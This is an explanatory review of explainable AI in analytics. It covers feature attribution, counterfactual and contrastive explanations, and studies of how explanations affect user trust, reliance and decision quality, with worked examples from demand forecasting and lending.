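# Explainable AI in analytics: its effect on user trust, error detection and decision quality

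## What is an AI explanation, and what is it supposed to do for an analyst?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to show people why a system produced its output. An explanation is information about those reasons that accompanies the output, such as a chart of the inputs that pushed a forecast up or down, a coloured patch on a photograph, or a sentence about what would have changed a decision. Whether it explains anything depends on the reader. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines a system as explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear to that audience.

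In analytics, an explanation is usually for someone who has to make a decision using a model's output. A demand planner at a retailer gets a forecast of next week's sales and has to order stock. A lender gets a score for the risk that an applicant will not repay, and a factory inspector gets a defect score for each product on the line. A data scientist must decide whether a trained model is fit to release. An analyst may now get a whole analysis written by an AI system, including charts and conclusions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem they share from the manager's side: decision makers can understand a logistic regression and defend it to executives, shareholders and regulators, but they can't do the same with a deep neural network.

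AI explanations are older than today's machine learning. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, reasoned about infections from hand-written rules. Users could ask it "why" and "how", and, as *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes, it would display the chain of inferences behind its conclusion. By the mid-1980s developers had noticed that users often wanted something other than a recap of the rules. Expert systems then fell out of favour, and research on explaining them dwindled for about two decades, a period Mueller and colleagues call the "Explainability Winter". Interest revived in the mid-2010s with machine learning, which was harder to explain because nobody had written the rules down and the developers themselves often did not understand how their systems worked. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme to help users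 "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as quoted in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025). Because the aim was appropriate trust, a programme that only raised trust would fail whenever the system was wrong.

### The main kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how it computes its output, as with the coefficients of a linear regression or the splitting rules of a small decision tree. A generalised additive model is slightly more complex. It adds up one curve per input, and an analyst can plot and inspect each curve. Simpler models need not be less accurate. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) trained an additive model and a more complex tree-based one to predict income from census data, and the two had test accuracies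 of 0.907 and 0.904. But even a simple type of model can be too large to understand. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out that no reader can make sense of a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of inputs matter, even if every weight is visible.

For complex models, the usual approach is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. This raises the problem of faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation describes what drove the output. Every post-hoc method leaves something out. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation which matched an opaque model completely would be the model itself, and if people could read it, the model would not have been opaque in the first place.

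Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one prediction. LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, estimates these shares by making many altered copies of the case, for example by dropping words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the original model on each copy and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original case counting most. The linear model's weights are the explanation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The linear model only has to match the original model near the case being explained, and if the original model behaves very irregularly even there, no simple model will match it faithfully.

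With images, attribution usually takes the form of a heatmap. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested one at a Siemens electronics factory. Workers judged product images with the help of an AI quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be, while the other group saw only the score (AI-only support). Both groups saw the same scores, so any benefit from the heatmap had to come from how workers used it rather than from more accurate predictions.

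A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. The textbook aim is to find the smallest change that flips the result, but Wachter and colleagues think several different counterfactuals may serve better, since the person may be unable to make the smallest change. They wrote for the applicant, who may want to understand the refusal, contest it or do better next time. A lender can read the same explanation as a sign of how far the case lay from the cut-off. For both readers, the explanation describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who finds a person trustworthy for being a Capricorn. "If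 this person were not a Capricorn" would correctly explain that belief, even though the belief is unfounded.

The lender could instead look at the few earlier applicants whose files most resemble this one and check whether they repaid. This kind of explanation includes some evidence from outside the model, but its usefulness depends on what the system counts as similar.

Finally, a language model can write text to justify its own output, which Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanation. This text is easier to read than a chart, and an AI-written analysis will often already include some. But it comes from the same system as the answer, and fluent reasons may not match the computation that produced that answer.

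### A forecast of 130 units

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, deserves a closer look because its numbers look so much like an invoice. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction and divide the gap between that average and the prediction at hand among the inputs:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for case $x$, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction, $M$ is the number of inputs, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, which can be negative.

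Suppose a store's average weekly demand, according to the model, is 100 units. Next week has a promotion, which adds 25, and a holiday, which adds 15. The price is higher than usual, which subtracts 10. The forecast is 100 + 25 + 15 − 10 = 130 units.

Where does the 25 come from? SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, records how far the expected forecast moves at each step, and averages over every possible order. The order matters whenever inputs interact. Suppose the model responds more strongly to a promotion in a holiday week than in an ordinary one:

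| Order of revealing | Expected forecast | Promotion's step | Holiday's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, then holiday | 100 → 120 → 140 | +20 | +20 |
| Holiday, then promotion | 100 → 110 → 140 | +30 | +10 |
| Average | | +25 | +15 |

Price moves the forecast by −10 wherever it comes in the order, which brings 140 down to 130. The general formula is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it:

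$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any subset without input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction; an absent input must get nothing; and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share must not fall. Exact calculation requires much more computation as inputs are added, because the number of subsets doubles with each one. Software therefore approximates the contributions, often by treating the inputs as independent.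 In a shop they rarely are, because promotions and prices tend to move together.

Even exact numbers are easy to misread. The baseline of 100 is an average over weeks with and without promotions, so the 25 is not how much the forecast would drop if the store cancelled the promotion. To get the forecast for the same week without the promotion, a planner has to run the model again.

The 25 also doesn't measure the effect of promotions. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, demonstrates this problem on simulated subscriber data, where every true effect is known because it was built in. They trained a model to predict renewals and applied SHAP to it. Customers who reported more bugs came out as more likely to renew, and customers with bigger discounts as less likely.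 In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and a discount slightly helps. Customers who need the product use it heavily, report its bugs and renew anyway, while the sales force saves its big discounts for people who were probably leaving. The model is good for predicting revenue, but a company that used it to set discounts would set them badly. Similarly, if the store's managers schedule promotions for weeks they already expect to be busy, part of the 25 is due to those weeks being busy anyway.

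The numbers also don't show whether 130 is right. SHAP contributions always add up to the model's output, even when that output is wrong. If a typing error in the price field had raised the forecast to 200, the contributions would have added up to 200.

### What the explanation is supposed to change

Despite these limits, researchers expect explanations to help. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how people explain things to each other, Miller (2017) describes the field's "running hypothesis" as the belief that users of more transparent systems will understand them better and therefore trust them. A fuller argument is that users can draw on knowledge the model lacks. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that users usually have prior knowledge of the subject and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons for it. This argument contains three promises,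 which the store example helps to separate.

An explanation is meant, among other things, to help users catch errors. Suppose head office cancelled the promotion on Friday and nobody updated the system. A forecast of 130 looks unremarkable on its own, but a planner who knows about the cancellation can spot the mistake in a chart that shows "promotion +25". Explanations can also expose problems with the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. That correlation is very hard to spot in the raw data but easy to spot in a list of the inputs that mattered to the model's predictions.

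Another is that users will add domain knowledge. The planner may know that roadworks will close the car park next week. This is private information, meaning that it has predictive value and the planner has it, but the model does not use it. The chart shows what the forecast already includes. Since the roadworks are not on it, the planner has a reason to go below 130, but should not add more stock for the holiday, which the forecast already includes.

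The last is appropriate trust. Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the system will serve their goal, whereas reliance is behaviour, following the system's output. The hope is that explanations lead the planner to trust the forecast as much as its accuracy justifies, following it in ordinary weeks and overruling it in the unusual weeks when it fails. Senoner and colleagues hypothesised that factory workers given heatmaps would follow the AI more often when it was right and overrule it more often when it was wrong.

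These benefits depend on how the user interprets the chart and acts on it. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises two similar models of the process, in which explanatory information leads to understanding, which then serves the user's goal. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) likewise separates producing facts about the model from the user's interpretation of them. For someone who has to place an order on Monday, it is more useful to divide the process into four steps: the explanation must be faithful to the model, and the user must read it correctly, be able to judge it, and act on that judgement. If each step independently succeeded four times in five, all four would succeed only about two times in five.

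In the store example, the explanation is unfaithful if the method attributes the promotion's effect to the holiday, which might happen when the two usually coincide. The planner would then see no sign of the cancelled promotion in the chart. Experiments have found unfaithful explanations in practice.

These charts are harder to read correctly than they look. A planner who takes the 25 to be the effect of removing the promotion will subtract it and order 105, which may be far from what the model would forecast without the promotion. Even after Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists standard tutorials on SHAP or on an additive model, few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

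To judge an explanation, the planner needs something to compare it with. They know the promotion was cancelled, but to tell whether 15 units is the right amount for this holiday, they would need to know roughly what the forecast should have been, which is what they wanted from the model. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the user verify the answer, and that most explanations fail to do this. One that succeeds is a highlighted route through a maze, which verifies a program's claim that the maze has a way out. They also call faithfulness largely irrelevant to such decisions, since anyone can check the route however the program found it. That seems right for explanations that contain evidence for the answer. But a feature attribution contains no such evidence and is useful to the planner only as a description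 of the model, so it still needs to be faithful.

The planner then has to correct the order. Spotting the cancelled promotion doesn't help if the order still goes out for 130, whether because the deadline is near, overruling the forecast needs a manager's signature, or the planner assumes the computer must have allowed for it. Roadworks are harder to correct for, because the planner has to estimate the size of their effect without any help from the chart. Trust also has to form over many such weeks, from judgements that are right more often than not. If the chart looks equally convincing in the weeks when the forecast is wrong, the planner will come to trust the system more without knowing any better when to overrule it.

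## How do people explain things to each other, and what follows for AI?

Tim Miller, an AI researcher then at the University of Melbourne, thought researchers in his field were designing explanations for themselves. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) compared this to Alan Cooper's account in *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames bad software on programmers who design it to suit themselves. Miller and his colleagues argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge how an explanation of it will help anyone else. They checked 17 papers on explainable AI from the reading list for a 2017 workshop on the subject. Four cited relevant research on how people explain things, and one built its method on such research. Of the 14 papers with a method to evaluate, ten reported no data from experiments on human behaviour. The sample is tiny, and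 researchers can do good work without citing psychologists. The LIME paper, which Miller and his colleagues praise, cited none of this research but reported tests of its explanations on people.

Miller's longer review, which came out as a journal article in 2019, sets out the research the field was missing. It draws on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, mostly about everyday explanations of why one particular thing happened. Miller takes four findings from them. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another; they pick out one or two causes; they prefer causes to statistics; and they explain as part of a conversation. His running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by these features:

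| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

### Why a spider and not a beetle?

Someone who asks why a thing happened usually has an alternative in mind. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door shut, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would have explained that too.

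In Miller's example, a user asks why a program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asked why it chose a fly instead of a beetle, the program would have to mention the eyes, because both insects have six legs. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose account Miller follows, says that a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative, or foil. One advantage is that the explainer doesn't need to know all the causes. Chin-Parker and Cantelon found a similar pattern in an experiment with pictures of robots. Participants asked to describe the robots listed more features, while those asked to explain why a robot belonged to its category concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories.

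Most authors in this literature think every why-question has a foil, even if nobody states it. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, because they think people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. The dispute matters little for analytics, since a planner who questions a forecast has usually seen a number they didn't expect.

Take the store's forecast of 130 units. The planner remembers that last week's forecast was 105 and asks why it has gone up. Suppose the system has the same promotion and the same raised price in both weeks, and only the holiday is new. Then "the holiday" is the complete answer, and it accounts for all 25 extra units. If one week in five has a holiday, whether or not there is a promotion, the SHAP charts for the two weeks contain these numbers:

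| | Last week | Next week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Promotion | +18.75 | +25 | +6.25 |
| Holiday | −3.75 | +15 | +18.75 |
| Price | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Forecast | 105 | 130 | +25 |

The planner can't get an answer from either chart, or by subtracting one from the other. The subtraction credits the promotion with 6.25 of the extra units, although nothing about the promotion changed, because SHAP splits the interaction between promotions and holidays across the two inputs. To answer the planner, a system would start from last week's inputs, change them to next week's and report which changes moved the forecast. If several inputs had changed and interacted, it would still have to divide the credit, but only among the inputs that changed.

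Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call SHAP and LIME "unilateral" because they explain a prediction without comparing it to a plausible alternative. Strictly speaking, SHAP does make a comparison, and the chart for next week correctly explains why the prediction is 130 rather than the average of 100. But few planners have that average in mind. They are thinking of last week, the same holiday last year or a similar store across town, and each of those comparisons has a different explanation.

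A foil is another outcome, whereas a counterfactual explanation, such as "if you had earned £45,000", describes other inputs. The distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes, as with a loan, because the foil of a refusal can only be an approval. A forecast could have been any number, so the system has to find out which one the user expected. Miller suggests asking, guessing from the situation, or defaulting to the normal case. For example, a program that diagnoses glaucoma could compare the patient with typical people who don't have it.

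### One or two causes

Spiders and beetles in the table differ in their legs, number of eyes, compound eyes and wings, but even with a beetle as the foil, the arthropod program mentions only the legs. People routinely select causes in this way because the full list is usually too long to be useful. The psychologist Denis Hilton charted the causes of a fatal car accident in a story of a few paragraphs and found more than 20 events and 30 causes.

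People tend to explain an event by whatever was abnormal about it. Miller describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which participants read about Mr Jones, who is killed when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view; in another he had taken his normal route but left work early. Participants imagined being his family and completed a sentence that began "if only". Those who read about the unusual route more often wished he had gone the normal way, and those who read about the early departure more often wished he had left on time. For the same reason, faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger shuttle disaster than oxygen in the atmosphere, although both were necessary for the explosion.

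A forecasting model may use hundreds of inputs. The planner wants to hear about the holiday and doesn't need to know that the store opens on Saturdays, even though the forecast depends on both. Extra detail can do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant facts about David, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study in which participants learned that the facts had been picked at random. Apparently people assume they are told things for a reason. A chart with forty small bars might make the holiday look less important in the same way.

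### Causes and probabilities

Miller argues that a statistical pattern rarely satisfies someone who wants a cause. He labels this finding "Probabilities probably don't matter", though he adds that truth and likelihood do matter. A student who gets 50% in an exam won't be content to hear that most students got about 50%. The teacher needs to explain why most of them did, or better, why this student did.

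People will also accept a somewhat less likely explanation if it is simpler. Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. When participants were not told how common the diseases were, they chose the single disease. Giving them that information weakened the preference, but they still needed the combination to be much more likely before they chose it. The preference weakened further when Lombrozo gave them the probability of the combination, so that they did not have to work it out themselves.

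Learned models don't fit this finding well. When the user in Miller's example asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". This correctly explains the program's behavior, which was caused by that pattern in the data, but not why spiders have eight legs. Likewise, the store's model adds units for a holiday because past holiday weeks sold more. A planner might prefer to hear that families stock up before the shops close. That may well be true, but it isn't in the sales data, and a system that offered it would be adding a reason the model didn't use.

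### Explanation as conversation

Hilton argued that explaining is a form of conversation and follows the conversational rules that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in the 1970s. Roughly, speakers should say what they have reason to believe, say as much as the other person needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight. Participants explained the assault to a partner, who was in fact one of the researchers. They adjusted their explanations to what they thought the partner already knew, and picked out unusual facts that they believed would be new to the partner.

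The arthropod program also has to hold a conversation. After it answers the question about the legs, the user asks how it counted them, and the program highlights them on the image. The user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs, and the program replies that its job is only to classify arthropods. To hold this conversation, it has to keep track of what it has already explained. Miller doesn't require the conversation to be in words, and a user could also ask by clicking on part of a chart.

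The store's marketing manager, who booked the promotion, doesn't need to be told about it, but a planner just back from leave may need to hear mainly about that. A SHAP chart shows them both the same bars, and it may come with every forecast even if nobody asked for it. Miller expects regular users to need fewer explanations as they get to know a system, and warns that unrequested explanations may become a distraction.

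### When a good explanation hides the mistake

This research describes what people ask for, offer and accept as explanations. An analyst also needs to know whether the forecast is right, and an explanation can meet all of Miller's criteria without helping the analyst judge that.

In the earlier example, head office cancelled a promotion without updating the system. When the planner asks why the forecast is 130 rather than last week's 105, the system answers "because of the holiday". This answer is short, relevant to the question and true of the model. It leaves out the promotion because the system has one recorded for both weeks. The explanation that is better in Miller's sense therefore omits the only bar in the clumsier SHAP chart that could have revealed the mistake.

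This is a problem with selection in general, since a mistake can easily be in an input that looks ordinary. Miller's review includes a study that is consistent with this. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness, then tested how well people understood the recommender. Completeness mattered more than accuracy, but people understood the recommender best when explanations were both accurate and complete, although these explanations required more effort from users.

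People also favor explanations that fit what they already believe. This is reasonable up to a point, because a planner who knows the store well should be suspicious of an explanation that contradicts that knowledge. But it doesn't help the planner notice when the model makes a mistake the planner would also have made.

Miller accepts that the explainer and the listener can want different things. He writes that when the aim is to create trust, a less likely explanation may be preferable if the listener finds it more convincing. Choosing explanations this way seems bad for anyone who has to decide whether to overrule a forecast, and language models make it easier because they write fluent reasons. In Miller's later proposal, "evaluative AI", the user makes a provisional decision and the system criticises it.

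Users can't easily tell whether an explanation has helped them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, named this problem the illusion of explanatory depth. People feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. Their confidence then collapses, according to the summary of the experiments in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion, so the original confidence can't have depended much on what people knew about the particular object.

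AI explanations can also make people think they understand more than they do. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, described in *Irresponsible Counselors*, users felt they understood a model after seeing its explanations, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2021 paper on designing such explanations, warns that more explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance.

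Having to produce an explanation oneself seems to break the illusion. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a summary of experiments by Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, who asked people to explain in detail how various policies would work. Doing so undermined the illusion and made their views more moderate, while listing reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did neither. A feature attribution chart gives the planner a list of reasons without requiring them to work out how a holiday would produce 15 extra sales, so the illusion can persist.

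### Experiments with contrastive explanations

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations help people make decisions. Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, was 62 and retired, got little exercise, and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. To find the foil, the option a participant would probably have chosen alone, the researchers trained a model on ordinary people's unaided choices and used it to predict what a typical participant would pick. For Natalie, it predicted resistance training. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, and that the AI suggested pilates because it does more for flexibility. The one-sided version listed everything in favour of pilates.

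The analysis covered 628 people, recruited online and split at random into five groups. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks with their group's form of support (or none), then five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI and set it up to be wrong on four of the 14 tasks. The percentages below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| What participants saw | Correct on their own afterwards | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
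|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | n/a |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with their own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned more than those who saw the one-sided explanation. The difference was statistically significant and amounted to a little less than half a question on a five-question test. There is weaker evidence that the foil, the alternative used for contrast, has to match what people think. The predicted foil did better than a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise was a fairly sensible suggestion. Using the participant's own first choice as the foil did not produce significantly more learning than the one-sided explanation, even though it should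 have been the perfect match.

While people were using the AI, the contrast made no significant difference to their decisions. They got 56% of the tasks right with the predicted foil and 58% with the one-sided explanation, and overreliance was the same. When the AI was wrong, participants who had its help chose correctly 14% of the time, against 29% for people working without it. Those four tasks were a hard test, because the AI recommended the mistake people were most likely to make anyway and the explanation compared it with an even worse option. But a real system that tends to make the same mistakes as its users would do much the same. Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident. Their experiment didn't test recommendations without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than a recommendation alone.

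The participants were non-experts who did a single kind of task and took the test straight afterwards. Even a small gain in skill could be worthwhile for a planner who will make the same decision every week for years, provided the gain lasts, which nobody has yet shown.

Newer studies have mostly asked people which explanations they like. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave members of the public written scenarios about AI decisions, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, with six styles of explanation. One style listed all the causes. Others were contrastive, comparing the person with someone who had received the opposite decision or with their own past. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand, and preferences depended on the situation and the person.

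*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, so the true reasons are available. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you do that?" has six parts, but the answer to "Why didn't you borrow a colleague's card?" needs only two: the agent had its own card, and it prefers using that one. If the user doesn't name an alternative, Winikoff's method keeps every reason that would matter for at least one plausible alternative. In a study with human participants, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, trusted the agent more and felt they understood it better. But explaining had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than no explanation.

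All of these are ratings of how an explanation seemed to the reader. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

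## How do researchers measure appropriate trust and decision quality?

Researchers measure trust, reliance and decision quality separately. Whether a planner trusts a forecast doesn't determine whether they follow it, and neither determines whether the order turns out to be right. An explanation can improve one of the three and make another worse.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of standard questionnaires, describes how McGrath and colleagues tested a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale on current AI applications and shortened it to three items. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers made a system more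 or less trustworthy, which is a minimum requirement for a trust scale. But a high score alone doesn't show good judgement, because the system may not deserve that trust.

Trust scores also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted an AI and meant to rely on it followed its advice more often, but their scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence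 also affect reliance.

### Four possible outcomes

To judge reliance, researchers also need to know whether the AI was right. For a yes-or-no decision there are four cases:

| | User follows the AI | User overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| AI is wrong | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision |

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers can't tell whether someone does this just from how often they follow the AI. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a user follows it in seven. If those are the seven where it is right, the user gets all ten right. If the user instead follows it in the three cases where it is wrong and overrides it in three where it is right, they get only four right.

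Accuracy alone can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people override the AI more often and choose those cases well, while with the other, they follow it nearly all the time. A company that wanted its staff to catch errors would want only the first, but it couldn't tell the two apart by comparing accuracy.

A reduction in overreliance doesn't by itself show that trust has become more appropriate, since people can achieve it by ignoring the AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a test of three interventions for users of language models. At least some versions of each intervention reduced overreliance, but the interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

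Grading people by whether their decisions turn out to be right can penalize sensible choices. If a forecast is right nine times in ten and nothing about this week looks unusual, a planner who follows it has made a sensible choice even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish grading reliance by outcome from grading it by strategy, which considers whether the AI or the person was more likely to be right given what was known at the time. Most experiments grade by outcome because it is easier. Over many cases, this does little harm when comparing two groups with the same AI, since bad luck affects both equally.

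### Who changed their mind?

The four cases leave out what the user would have decided alone. If a loan officer and an AI independently reach the same wrong answer, the table records overreliance, though the AI didn't mislead anyone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They count only the cases in which exactly one of the two was right at the start, and calculate two ratios:

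$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose a bank tests its loan officers on 100 old loans. For each loan an officer predicts whether the borrower repaid, sees the AI's prediction and gives a final answer. Some officers get AI-only support, and others also get an explanation. Officers in both groups would start with the same record, and keep any answer the AI agrees with:

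| Who was right at first | Loans | Finally right, AI-only support | Finally right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the officer | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 80 |

With AI-only support, relative AI reliance is 15/25 (60%) and relative self-reliance is 9/15 (60%). With the explanation, they are 20/25 (80%) and 5/15 (33%). Officers who see explanations accept more good advice but give up twice as many of their own right answers as they keep. These changes nearly cancel out, so accuracy rises by only one point, from 79 to 80.

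Even that point depends on all mistakes costing the same. Suppose every mistake the officers accept from the AI is a bad loan and costs twice as much as any other mistake. With AI-only support, they accept 11 of the AI's mistakes and make 10 others, for a total cost of 32. With explanations, they accept 15 and make 5 others, for a total of 35. The group with explanations therefore loses the bank more money, even though it makes one fewer mistake.

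Overall appropriate reliance can rise without evidence that explanations helped people recognise bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

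Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Half of the participants also saw the words that had influenced the AI, highlighted with LIME. The researchers picked the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong.

| | AI-only support | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
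| Trust (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlights made people accept more good advice, though the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The small drop in relative self-reliance could easily be chance. Trust didn't change, so researchers using only a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the change from first to final answer did, so the conclusion about accuracy depends on which measure researchers report. Participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of both its good and bad advice.

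Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice can change how they treat that advice. They may examine it more carefully than usual, or they may cling to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why their participants accepted so little good advice. The procedure also differs from how planners and lenders often work, since they often see the system's output before forming a view. Researchers can instead use other people's unaided answers to estimate what a user would have said, but this is also an approximation.

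In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed standard for measuring appropriate reliance. Sixteen experiments reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and only 8 underreliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so these measures have rarely been tested on professionals making decisions in their own field.

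### When the answer is a number

A demand planner doesn't simply accept or reject a forecast of 130 units, but can order 120. For numerical advice, researchers measure reliance with the weight of advice:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If a planner first estimates 100, sees advice of 130 and settles on 120, they have moved 20 of the 30 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is about 0.67. A weight of 0 means that the planner ignored the advice, 1 that they adopted it, and 0.5 that they averaged the two numbers. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and erratic when the two are close. For example, a planner who goes from 128 to 125 after seeing advice of 130 gets a weight of −1.5.

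Like the rate of following, the weight of advice doesn't show whether changing the estimate was wise. If the store sells 125 units, moving from 100 to 120 cuts the planner's error from 25 to 5. If head office has cancelled the promotion and the store sells 105, the same move raises the error from 5 to 15. The weight is 0.67 in both cases. A useful experiment compares the weight people give to good and bad forecasts, and their errors before and after the advice. Such experiments are scarce in this literature. Only one of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review asked participants for a number.

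### How much better could the decisions have been?

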